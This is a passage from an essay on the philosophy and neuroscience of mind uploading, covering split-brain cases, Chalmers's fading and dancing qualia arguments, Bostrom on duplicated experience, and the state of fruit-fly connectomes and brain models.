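BT showed no sign of disconnection on any task. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) report brain scans showing that activity in the two hemispheres remained closely coordinated in patients with a partial cut but not in those with a complete one. Sperry had already cited animal experiments in which a one-centimetre strand was enough. The recent researchers were surprised that BT's strand, in a region that usually handles vision, also supported touch and language. They tested him about six years after surgery and, according to *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), hypothesise that his brain had rerouted its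 connections in that time.

This evidence doesn't settle whether patients with a complete cut have one consciousness or two, as de Haan and colleagues agree. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, so that a scanner could read each hemisphere's answer separately. Two independent agents choosing at random would pick the same option a quarter of the time. But two hemispheres with a shared past might have the same favourites, so frequent matches wouldn't prove there was a single subject.

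### How many minds is that?

Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, argued that the question may have no answer. He considered five descriptions of a split-brain patient and found a serious problem with each.

Nagel thought that what the patient's left hand does is too intelligent and purposeful for the patient's only mind to be in the left hemisphere. He therefore rejected both the view that the right hemisphere works unconsciously and the view that it has conscious experiences that don't amount to a mind. If a person with only a right hemisphere did the same things, nobody would hesitate to say that they had a mind.

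It is unclear whether a split-brain patient has one mind or two. Outside the laboratory the patient acts as one person, and the two hemispheres cooperate too closely for two minds to be the natural description. A single mind containing both sets of experiences fits the cooperation better, but we expect someone who sees two shapes at once to be able to compare them. Nagel couldn't imagine what it would be like to have a mind that saw both but couldn't compare them.

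In his fifth description, the patient has one mind in everyday life and two during experiments. But the experiments don't change the patient's brain in any way that could plausibly create a second mind and remove it afterwards.

Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits split-brain patients. We count minds by assuming that certain abilities occur together, and surgery can separate them. He thought the same might be true to a lesser extent of everyone, since an intact brain is also made of connected parts, though they are better connected.

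A defender of two minds can reply that cooperation is weak evidence of unity, since two people who shared a body from birth, heard the same conversations and wanted the same food would rarely have reason to disagree. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, accepts that split-brain patients have two minds but argues that each patient is one person. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, extend Nagel's conclusion, arguing that the number of conscious subjects need not always be a definite whole number.

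Scientific theories of consciousness also disagree about how many subjects a split brain contains. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and de Haan and colleagues think this implies two subjects, because each hemisphere can broadcast on its own. Integrated information theory also implies two, because it holds that a conscious subject exists wherever information is most integrated, and each hemisphere is more integrated than the severed pair. Recurrent processing theory allows a single subject to have experiences that the brain doesn't integrate, so there may still be only one.

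### When half of Ruth's brain is a computer

No one has connected half a human brain to an emulation of the other half, so what follows is inferred from the patients. Suppose the clinic first replaces Ruth's right hemisphere with an emulation and links it to her left hemisphere by radio. The link now carries the signals her corpus callosum used to carry, and it could fail in several ways.

Ruth's link might carry too little information. BT's centimetre of fibres suggests that a connection can lose most of its capacity without dividing the person. But his brain probably had years to adapt, whereas Ruth's link could lose capacity in a second. Earlier patients with a similar remnant did show some disconnection when researchers tested them within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues also suggest that the brain may be unable to reorganise if the number of remaining fibres falls below a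 threshold. If so, a clinic could reduce the link's capacity step by step, see no change, and then divide Ruth's consciousness at the next step.

A delay is a different problem. If the computer is 3,000 kilometres away, a signal travelling at the speed of light needs 20 milliseconds for the round trip, before the program has calculated anything. For comparison, *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which pools fifty years of patient data, estimates that patients with a complete cut need about 36 to 61 milliseconds longer to respond when one hemisphere sees a flash and the other controls the hand. This doesn't show that a lag of that length divides consciousness, because the patients are slow from losing the direct route, and nobody has slowed that route while leaving it intact. A short lag could make Ruth clumsy without dividing her consciousness.

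Loss of synchrony seems more dangerous, because the two halves can then start to do different things. If the program freezes, Ruth may be in much the same state as a patient in a Wada test, in which doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere to find out which hemisphere handles language. She would lose some abilities for a while, but no second subject would come into existence. But if the link breaks and the program keeps running on input from its own camera, both halves can go on perceiving and learning separately. If engineers restored the link ten minutes later, they would have to reconcile two sets of memories of that period.

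Matching activity in the two halves wouldn't prove that they were connected. Two people watching the same film have similar brain activity at the same moments. In a study described in a Cognitive Neuroscience Society abstract, eight split-brain patients watched a film in a scanner so that researchers could find out how far shared input makes separate hemispheres look connected. Ruth's halves would always share input because they have the same ears.

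Whether Ruth's mind could divide depends on where the clinic starts. Replacing one hemisphere creates a border at which the brain could split into two working systems, each rich enough to support a mind. Replacing neurons scattered throughout the brain doesn't create two such systems. A faulty link would then disrupt all of Ruth's thinking, which would be more like delirium than division. Scattered replacement seems safer in this respect, though it would need far more connections between tissue and machine.

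The digital half's contribution also depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Integrated information theory implies that an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs. If that is correct, replacing Ruth's right hemisphere would shrink her existing stream of consciousness rather than create a second one, even if the link worked perfectly.

### The red uniforms

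In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) argues that a perfect replacement would not reduce anyone's consciousness. He defends the principle of organisational invariance, that systems with the same functional organisation have exactly similar experiences. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache hurts. His argument about gradual replacement also supports his optimism about uploading, but here it addresses only whether anyone feels anything and doesn't settle who that is.

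He supposes that the principle is false and that Robot, a silicon isomorph of his own brain, feels nothing. The argument then runs:

1. There is a series of brains between Chalmers and Robot, each with slightly more silicon than the last and all with the same functional organisation.
2. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades.
3. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because swapping one neuron would then switch a whole field of experience on or off.
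4. If it fades, some brain in the middle has weak experiences but judges them to be vivid.
5. It is very unlikely that a rational, attentive being could be so wrong about its own experience.
6. So experience probably neither vanishes nor fades, and Robot is conscious.

Chalmers calls the being partway through the replacement Joe (not the split-brain patient of the same name). At a basketball game, Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms but sees only pale pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. When people fall asleep, their experience also fades, but so does their ability to describe the room. Joe, by contrast, can still distinguish every shade of red and is mistaken only about what seeing them is like.

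John Searle imagined instead that, as silicon chips replace your neurons, you realise you are going blind and try to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly say that you see a red object. Chalmers replies that this realisation would need a physical basis, unless beliefs are independent of everything physical. Your remaining neurons are doing what they would do in a healthy brain, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons did, so neither could provide the basis for a new belief that you are going blind.

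Some real patients are badly wrong about their own experience, such as people with blindness denial, who insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that illness has damaged these patients' reasoning, whereas Joe's reasoning works normally.

The more serious objection is that the set-up determines Joe's reports. Because he is a functional isomorph, he will call the uniforms bright red whether he sees red, pink or nothing, so nothing he says or does can support step 5. That step rests on our experience of ordinary people, who all have biological brains. Someone who suspects that silicon feels nothing already rejects Robot's claim to be conscious. They have little reason to trust the same claim from someone who is half silicon, and may think that replacing neurons with chips is what makes introspection fail.

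Chalmers admits that the argument isn't a proof, but it does show that his opponents have to accept that people's judgements about consciousness could be completely disconnected from consciousness itself. That is a hard conclusion to accept, but a biological theorist may be willing to do so. Chalmers also expects that once people have friends with partly silicon brains, few will doubt that those friends are conscious. He is probably right, but people would believe this even if their friends' experience had faded.

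### A switch between red and blue

Fading qualia, even if the argument works, leaves open whether Ruth's upload would have the same experiences as Ruth. It might see blue where she saw red and call it "red", as she did. Chalmers has a second argument against this:

1. Suppose Ruth sees red and her silicon isomorph, looking at the same apple, sees blue.
2. Replace her brain in ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must make a difference large enough to notice.
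3. For that stage, build the silicon circuit and install it beside the neurons it would replace, with a switch that puts one or the other in control.
4. Each time someone flips the switch, Ruth's experience of the apple changes noticeably, and flipping it back and forth makes her experience "dance".
5. Her functional organisation stays the same, so she notices nothing, even while staring at the apple.
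6. It is extremely unlikely that someone could miss such a change while paying full attention, so the supposition is probably false.

Ruth has both experiences within seconds, which makes her failure to notice harder to accept than Joe's. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, does not find her failure absurd. Suppose the replaced circuit is in the visual areas at the back of the brain, and introspection depends on signals that reach the front. Because the chip sends exactly the same signals as the neurons did, no information about the difference would reach the front, and introspection would miss it.

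Chalmers also answers this objection by pointing out that molecules in the brain change all the time without affecting what its circuits do. If experience could change while function stayed the same, our own experience might be changing now. We normally dismiss that idea because we assume we would notice, but if Schwitzgebel's explanation were right, we couldn't assume that. This is a problem for the objection but doesn't refute it, since a critic could say that only large differences in material matter.

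The experiment's result is predictable. Chalmers says he would report a constant red and become even more convinced of his view, and Ruth would do the same whichever view was true.

Both arguments also assume a perfect replacement. A lag or a broken link changes how the brain functions, so the partly replaced brain is no longer an isomorph and the arguments no longer apply. Ruth could take comfort from them only if the clinic first showed that its hardware met this standard.

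### One computer cut lengthwise

Chalmers assumes that fading would make experience paler or quieter. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes how experience could diminish without changing in quality. He starts with two brains in exactly the same state and asks whether there are two experiences or one.

Bostrom thinks that two identical brains have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, the same unwelcome result as replication futility. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, so every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere. If duplicates shared one experience, nobody could cause new pain, because the same pain would already exist elsewhere. Your brain might also become conscious at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere before, and lose consciousness at 10:34, when it entered a state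 that had already occurred elsewhere.

Zuboff (1990) argues the opposite, using a thought experiment in which surgeons exchange two identical brains piece by piece until each is where the other began. You never seem to move during the exchange, yet you end up on the other side of the room, so he concludes that you were in both places from the start. He thinks all conscious life ultimately has only one subject. Bostrom replies that the exchange is compatible with two streams of consciousness throughout, whichever brain we decide to call yours.

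Granting that two brains have two experiences, at what point does one become two? Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program is conscious, and imagines splitting such a computer lengthwise:

1. Current flows through the computer's copper wires as it runs the program.
2. Someone imagines a plane along the middle of each wire, across which no current happens to flow.
3. Someone inserts a thin sheet of insulation along that plane, and does the same to every other component.
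4. Someone pulls the halves apart and moves one to another room.

Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving circuits that are already separate shouldn't matter either, so the second experience must appear at step 3, when the insulation is added. The insulation blocks no current that was actually flowing, but it prevents current from crossing between the two halves of a wire. Without it, if something had blocked the upper half, current could have gone around through the lower half. With it, each half would respond on its own if it received different input. Bostrom concludes that two runs make two experiences when they are independent in this way, and that doubling the amount of metal is not enough.

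Engineers often protect important systems by running each calculation on duplicate hardware, and a clinic might do the same for Ruth. If the duplicates combine their results after every basic operation, then on Bostrom's account there is only one stream of consciousness, because no single operation is complex enough to be conscious. If they run separately for an hour and compare results at the end, there are two Ruths for that hour, with identical thoughts. The clinic might then create a second subject without noticing, and end it whenever it switched off the spare hardware.

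Part of a stream of consciousness could exist twice. If the circuits for vision were the only ones to run independently for long enough, and they were sufficient for visual experience, there might be two experiences of seeing the sea and one of hearing the waves.

Bostrom also considers insulation that sometimes lets signals through at random, and computers built from unreliable parts. If each part is only 99% likely to respond correctly, but on one occasion every part happens to do so, it is unclear whether the program really ran or chance merely produced the same result. As the parts become less reliable, there seems to be no exact point at which the answer changes. Bostrom suggests that the quantity of experience declines smoothly, so that a machine might support 0.85 of a mind. On this view, the quantity of a pain could fall from one unit to 0.3 while the pain felt just as bad to whoever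 had it. He says there would be less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person suffers it instead of two.

If Joe's experience faded in this way, he would be right about everything. The uniforms would look bright red to him, and there would be less of that experience. Bostrom has found a gap in step 4 of Chalmers's first argument, though he notes that organisational invariance may still be true. He also gives no reason why silicon should cause this kind of fading. In his examples, the quantity of experience falls because parts are unreliable or only partly separated, and good chips might be more reliable than neurons. On his account, replacing Ruth's neurons could even increase her quantity of experience, and she wouldn't notice that either.

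### When the device stops following the brain

Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) combines these problems. Everyone in it has a small computer, the jewel, implanted in their brain. The jewel receives the same sensory input as the brain, and a second device keeps adjusting it until its output matches the brain's. Most people switch in their twenties, when surgeons connect the jewel to the body and destroy the brain. The narrator's wife switches before he does and writes to tell him how easy it was, but she would have written the same thing if the jewel felt nothing.

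Two months before his own operation, the adjusting device fails. The narrator finds that he can't move his body, which carries on without him. He concludes that he is the jewel. He lets the surgeons destroy the brain as planned, takes over the body and looks forward to a very long life.

His predicament is like the one Searle described, but Chalmers's reply doesn't apply to it. A partly silicon brain has nowhere to form a horrified thought that the person can't voice, whereas the jewel is a complete second system whose own circuits can form a belief that the brain lacks. Trapped thoughts are therefore a danger of running a device beside the brain, not of replacing the brain's parts with perfect substitutes.

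The number of streams before the fault is less clear. By Bostrom's test there were probably two, since the jewel could have computed something different if it had received different input. Each would have believed it was moving the hand, but only the brain would have been right. However, the adjusting device corrected the jewel whenever it strayed from the brain, never the reverse, and Bostrom's wires have no such one-way control. If the corrections came every few milliseconds, the jewel might never have had a thought of its own long enough to count as independent. If they came once a day, it had a separate life between corrections, though the device kept erasing its differences from the brain.

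Ruth could face the same situation in Wiley and Koene's instantaneous replacement, before the switch, while the prosthetic neurons are still learning from her own. If each device only receives signals from the neuron beside it and that neuron's neighbours, the devices don't yet form a second brain. If they also send signals to one another so that engineers can rehearse the switch, they may already form a second subject. That subject would survive the switch and the one in the tissue would not, but an observer wouldn't notice the loss because Ruth would still finish her sentence.

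### Putting two minds together

Merging is the reverse of division. Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola compare it to a split-brain operation run backwards, in which engineers create connections between two brains. A few connections might only help two people communicate, but enough connections might make them one mind. Sotala and Valpola think this could happen through an artificial extension of the cortex. The extension might also be a route to uploading if a person's mind gradually came to depend on it more than on the ageing brain.

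BT's remaining centimetre hints that merging might not need an enormous number of connections, but his case is weak evidence for merging because his hemispheres had developed together and already shared a past. Two strangers' brains would have no common way of representing a face or a word, so a link between them would at first carry mostly noise. Uploads A and B would be much easier to merge because their wiring was identical at the start.

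If engineers did connect them, there might again be no exact moment at which two subjects became one. *Mind is uncountable* suggests treating the assumption that minds come in whole numbers as a practical simplification, which brain-computer interfaces and digital minds could make harder to maintain. A more immediate concern for A and B would be that their conflicting desires could weaken or cancel each other, as Parfit expected when he discussed fusion along with division in 1971. If A had spent a year wanting to finish Ruth's book and B had spent it wanting to sail, the person who emerged might not care much about either.

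## What is lost or altered in the scan and the model

Chalmers's arguments about fading and dancing qualia assume that each replacement part does exactly what the original did. Ruth's clinic has no such parts, and it has to preserve her brain, slice and image it, trace her neurons through the images, decide how each neuron and synapse behaves, and run the result. Each step can lose something, and at several steps software or a modeller fills gaps with guesses.

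The fruit fly is the best animal for following these steps because its brain is the largest that anyone has both mapped in full and turned into a running model.

### Before the first slice

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) discusses a good laboratory method of preservation, which fixes the brain with aldehydes, chemicals that lock its molecules in place, and then stores it at a very low temperature. This preserves the wiring, the shapes of the cells and probably most of the proteins. It also ends all electrical activity and lets the chemical differences across cell membranes fade. Ruth would lose whatever she was thinking at the time. Her long-term memories should be safer, since patients keep theirs after operations in which the brain's electrical activity stops.

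Cold can alter the brain's structure. Many synapses sit on dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's branches. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, spines disappear when the tissue gets cold and return in the same places when it warms up. The living tissue evidently keeps some record of where they belong. But if the clinic chilled Ruth's brain before fixing it, the microscopes might show neurons without their spines, and nobody could find out where the spines had been by warming the fixed tissue.

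Biostasis practitioners are not confident that preservation would keep the information needed for revival. McKenzie and colleagues asked 22 of them to imagine that they, or someone they knew, died within the next month, and to estimate the chance that each of several problems would by itself destroy that information. The highest average estimate was 38%, for the possibility that today's methods are inadequate even when everything goes to plan. The next highest were 36% for dying too far from a provider, 35% for a badly executed procedure and 34% for a death that nobody noticed soon enough.

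These figures can't be multiplied to give overall odds, because someone who expects revival to be very hard will give high answers to all of the questions. The 38% is also an average of guesses that nobody can yet check, but it is hard to dismiss as too pessimistic because it comes from people who have reason to be optimistic.

Even in the ideal case, preserving a person today starts from worse conditions than laboratory work. Current law allows it to begin only after a doctor has pronounced death, whereas researchers routinely start on animals that are still alive. Longer delays do more damage. McKenzie and colleagues asked respondents how long after the heart stops there would be an even chance that tracing at least 95% of synapses to their cells had become impossible, assuming the body was cooled from the first minutes. Most answered between a few hours and a few days. Many researchers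 believe that the blood vessels stop carrying fixative properly well before that.

### Sixty-six pieces of a fly

On 3 September 2026, researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and several other institutions published a map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) had already described the map in a preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*. The map covers 166,691 neurons in a volume of less than a tenth of a cubic millimetre.

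Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* explains that the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces. An electron microscope scanned the surface of each piece, the machine shaved off a very thin layer, and the microscope scanned again. The scanning took seven microscopes 13 months.

Cutting leaves a small gap wherever two pieces met. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes Michał Januszewski of Google as saying that the team used a generative AI model to make the tissue look as if the seams were not there. This makes nerve fibres easier to trace, but the image at each seam is a guess about what the fly had there. If the model joins a fibre to the continuation of a neighbouring one, the result will look like ordinary tissue. Such an error might be harmless in a fly map that biologists use to study circuits, but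 in a map of Ruth's brain it could attach part of one memory to part of another.

Other software then traced each neuron by filling the space inside its membrane from one image to the next. Correcting its mistakes took an estimated 44 person-years. Some cells at the edge of the sample, such as light-sensing neurons from the eyes, were too damaged to reconstruct.

The synapses are much less complete than the neurons. Software marked 312 million contacts. About 82% of its detections were correct, and it found about 81% of the real contacts. But only 40.1% of the marked contacts had a corrected neuron on both sides, and the rest involved fragments that nobody had attached to a cell. This explains why some news reports give the fly 300 million connections and others 125 million.

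If detection and tracing fail independently, the finished wiring diagram contains about 0.81 × 0.401, or roughly a third, of the fly's synapses. But neurons often connect through many synapses. If two neurons share 50 synapses and each synapse has a one-third chance of reaching the diagram, the chance of missing the link altogether is less than one in a hundred million. If they share only one, the diagram will probably omit the link. A map of this quality therefore keeps strong connections but loses many weak ones, and would preserve Ruth's memories poorly if they depended on weak connections.

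An earlier map, of a female fly's brain, was made from images that had been reversed, so the fly's left side appeared as its right. The FlyWire project published the finished map in October 2024, with 139,255 corrected neurons. Researchers could easily correct for the reversal once they discovered it, but until then every connection in the map had looked plausible.

### The same rule for every neuron

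A connectome does nothing until somebody specifies how its neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for the female fly. They used a version of the map in which people had corrected 127,400 neurons, and gave every neuron the same simple rule:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its input. When another neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them if the sender is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The input then fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage follows it more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and drifts back to its resting value V_rest of −52 millivolts when the input stops. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and cannot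 fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

On these numbers, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. Most neurons in the model therefore fire only when several inputs add up.

The wiring and synapse counts came from the scanned fly, but almost everything else was borrowed or assumed. Shiu and colleagues classed neurons as excitatory or inhibitory using software predictions, made from the images, of which chemical each neuron uses to signal. The voltages and timings came from earlier work on other flies. They adjusted only one number, the 0.275 millivolts, so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive the motor neuron MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

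The model leaves out the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical links called gap junctions, and the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. Its neurons are also silent until something stimulates them, whereas living neurons often fire without any stimulus.

The model worked surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of its predictions with experiments on living flies, and 91% were correct. In the largest test, they used light to switch on 106 types of neuron one at a time and watched whether the flies extended their proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. Since few types caused extension, answering "no" every time would have been correct for 92 of the 106, compared with 101 for the model. Outside this test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

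Other results are more impressive because nobody could have guessed them from the base rate. Researchers had thought that one little-understood group of taste neurons attracted flies to food. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Living flies behaved the same way. In the circuit that makes flies clean their antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell. The model predicted that only one group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this.

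The model's failures show the effects of the details it leaves out. A neuron called Phantom makes flies extend their proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that normally inhibits a third. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons start out silent, so Phantom had no activity to suppress. Another neuron, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in real flies but hardly mattered in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that it signals with a neuropeptide, a type of chemical messenger that the model leaves out. When they disabled a gene that Usnea would need to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as they did when Usnea was switched off.

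None of this tested whether the model resembled the particular fly whose brain was scanned. That fly was dead, so the experiments used others. The model's successes therefore concern wiring that flies share, but individual flies differ. Scientific American reports that the scanned female had almost twice as many neurons in the mushroom body, a structure involved in smell, as a fly whose brain researchers had partly mapped earlier. The other fly may have starved while it was growing. If a model of Ruth's brain were equally successful, that might show that it resembled a human brain, but not that it resembled hers in particular.

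### A body for the fly

On 8 March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) that it had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body. The brain model received sensory signals from a virtual world and controlled the body, which walked, cleaned itself and fed. Andregg reported "91% behavior accuracy" and argued that getting such a good result from simple neurons shows how much information the wiring contains.

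The announcement doesn't explain how anyone measured that 91%. The figure matches the proportion of Shiu's predictions that were correct, but most of those predictions concerned which neurons respond to a taste or trigger a movement, so that proportion doesn't measure how often the model behaves like a fly.

A sharper criticism came from supporters of brain emulation. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that the stepping and grooming movements were already programmed into the body, and the brain model only switched them on and off. A body preprogrammed to walk will turn almost any signal into walking, so even a random-number generator could make it look like a fly. The glowing neural activity in Eon's video came from a separate model of the visual system, which other researchers had trained to do a task. The virtual world was also so simple that the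 fly may have had only one sensible thing to do at each moment.

Andregg concedes that the scan didn't include the fly's body, so the company could not trace the motor neurons and had to connect brain signals with known effects to the matching movements. He also acknowledges that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories, because nothing it experiences changes its connections.

The criticism shows convincingly that watching the fly walk told viewers very little about whether its brain was right. It doesn't invalidate Shiu's experiments, which tested the brain model without the body. But the word "upload" suggests that a particular animal has been transferred, and neither Shiu's tests nor Eon's video gives any evidence of that. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, expect an emulation's connections to change with experience, and by that standard Eon's fly is not yet an emulation.

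| Feature | Shiu's brain model (2024) | Eon's fly (March 2026) | Male map (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Measured in one female's brain | Same data | Measured in one male's brain and nerve cord |
| Strength of connections | Synapses counted, each assumed equally strong | Same assumption | Synapses counted |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | Inferred from images by software | Same method | Signalling chemicals inferred by software |
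| Firing threshold and timing | Borrowed from other flies, same for every cell | Same rule | Not included |
| Activity at rest | Assumed to be zero | Same assumption | Not included |
| Movement | Read from the firing of a few neurons | Mostly programmed into the body | Motor neurons traced, no body |
| Learning | None | None | None, since a map is static |

The male map should remove one of Eon's difficulties. It includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with its connection to the brain intact, so modellers can trace a signal from the eyes to the neurons that move the legs. But the map alone does not make the fly run. As IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* notes, it mainly describes shapes and connections, and the hobbyists who have used it to control video games had to choose themselves which neurons would press which buttons.

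### From a fly to Ruth

Ruth has about half a million times as many neurons as the male fly. If correcting the map took the same effort per neuron, her brain would need some 23 million person-years. This estimate is probably too low, because human neurons are larger and more complicated. People can't do that much work, so the clinic would have to rely on software that hardly anyone checks.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that new AI methods have cut some of the most important tracing errors to a tenth or less. The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, Ruth's connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion.

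The largest pieces of mammalian brain mapped at this resolution are about a cubic millimetre each. The mouse sample contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain, and people have fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* says the fly researchers plan to map fish next.

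Images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. Images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than two thousand times as much. Zanichelli and colleagues describe AI-based compression that shrinks such data by up to 128 times, which would reduce Ruth's scan to about 20 exabytes. Compressing the images that much would almost certainly discard part of them. Losing only camera noise would be harmless, but if a detail that mattered was lost too, nobody could rescan it, because Ruth's original tissue would be gone.

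Running the model is a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple simulation of a mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, while one of the best current processors has 288 gigabytes. Such a processor could do the arithmetic, but it is hard to store the model and move signals between machines quickly enough.

Recording brain activity is the most persistent bottleneck. Microscopes can scan fixed tissue over years, but a living brain has to be recorded in real time, through tissue that scatters light and tolerates few electrodes. The best simultaneous recordings of individual neurons cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about 1% in mice. Even a full recording might not be enough to determine a model's settings, because different settings can produce the same activity. Researchers would also have to stimulate neurons and observe what changed.

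For the foreseeable future, then, a clinic could know which of Ruth's neurons were connected but not how most of them behaved. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that researchers will learn to infer behaviour from structure in small animals and then apply what they learn to larger brains. If the structure doesn't contain enough information, the clinic will have to use typical values for each kind of cell, and Ruth's upload would keep her wiring but lose what was distinctive about how her neurons behaved.

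### Connections, strengths or molecules

Eon thinks wiring and synapse counts explain much of what a brain does. Shiu's results give this some support, because they depended heavily on the pattern of connection strengths. With the correct strengths, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation, but when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the strengths at random, it did so in only 1 of 100. But feeding and grooming are instincts, which evolution built into the wiring of every fly. Ruth's memories of her wedding came from experience, which may leave traces in finer details.

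Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 312 neuroscientists whether long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular details. Other researchers had called this view a clear consensus, and 70.5% agreed. But when asked what someone would have to measure to read a memory from a preserved brain, most included the types and locations of at least some individual molecules.

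These answers can be consistent. The strength of a synapse depends partly on the number and type of its receptor molecules, so someone can believe both that synaptic strengths store memories and that measuring them requires looking at molecules. Electron microscopes show very little of this molecular detail. Expansion microscopy, an alternative that swells the tissue so that ordinary light can resolve small structures, can keep labels on particular proteins. Researchers have shown that it can trace dense tissue in the mouse cortex, but they haven't mapped a whole brain at that resolution.

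A minority of researchers doubt that synapses store memories at all. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, acknowledge that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but argue that conclusive evidence is lacking. Other candidates include chemical changes to a neuron's DNA, changes in the channels that determine how easily it fires, and the mesh of molecules around it. Several mechanisms might also each store the same memory, in which case a scan could miss one of them without losing the memory.

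The dispute affects how likely neuroscientists think an emulation is. Their median estimate was 40% that someone could in theory use a well-preserved brain, without any recordings of that individual, to build an emulation with the original's long-term memories. The estimate rose to 62% with detailed recordings from the same animal. The first figure fits Ruth's case fairly well, since nobody can record most of her neurons.

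Respondents disagreed more than a median of 40% suggests. Answers to a related question, whether someone could decode at least some memories from a preserved brain, clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was 30% among researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 50% among the others, though the difference could be due to chance. The response rate was 12.1% among the memory specialists and 7.3% among the rest, whose email addresses came from the abstracts in a computational neuroscience conference's booklets. All three researchers who ran the survey have an interest in preserving brains, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have reduced the number of people who replied out of enthusiasm for brain preservation.

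Respondents' median forecast gave even odds of a mouse emulation by about 2065 and a human one by about 2125.

### Does the upload need a noisy brain?

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, thinks that even a scan that measured every connection, connection strength and molecule could leave out something essential, the brain's randomness.

Sandberg and Bostrom see no harm in a digital computer rounding off a neuron's voltage, because they require only that a model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Shores argues in an "argument for noise" that the model must reproduce this noise too, because random errors help a brain learn and adapt by letting neurons try out new connections and strengths.

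Neural noise may also be hard to imitate. Some studies find that it is 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, Shores calls such noise "wild". In wild noise, extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and each event goes on influencing later ones. An upload and its original could therefore diverge widely, and Shores suggests that the clinic might have produced an entirely different person.

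The first part of this argument is a useful warning. In Shiu's model, only the input signals are random, and the neurons follow their rule exactly. An upload built that way might become rigid or learn poorly. But programmers can generate 1/f noise on an ordinary computer, and a neuron's voltage stays within limits however extreme the noise is.

The conclusion about identity doesn't follow either, because the same noise acts on Ruth. If it could turn her upload into a different person within a year, it could do the same to her if she were never uploaded. The clinic would distort her only if it gave the upload noise of the wrong kind or strength.

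### A trillion mistakes

Suppose the clinic gets 99% of Ruth's synapses right, which is far better than the fly maps. If she has 10¹⁴ synapses, it still gets a trillion wrong, or about 12 for each neuron. Whether she would notice depends on where the mistakes are.

As an illustration, suppose that each of her memories has 1,000 synapses to itself and survives unless more than 100 of them are wrong.

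- **Scattered errors.** Every synapse has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A memory then has 10 wrong synapses on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. The chance that it has more than 100 is less than one in 10⁶⁰. All of Ruth's memories survive.
- **Concentrated errors.** The mistakes fall in blocks, so that 1% of memories have every synapse wrong and the others have none. If Ruth has a million memories, she loses 10,000 of them.

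Random failures to detect synapses would produce scattered errors, while a torn slice, a bad seam, or a blocked blood vessel that kept the fixative out of one region could produce concentrated ones. One per cent of a human brain is about 14 cubic centimetres, roughly a tablespoonful, and a stroke that destroyed that much tissue in the wrong place could take away a person's speech.

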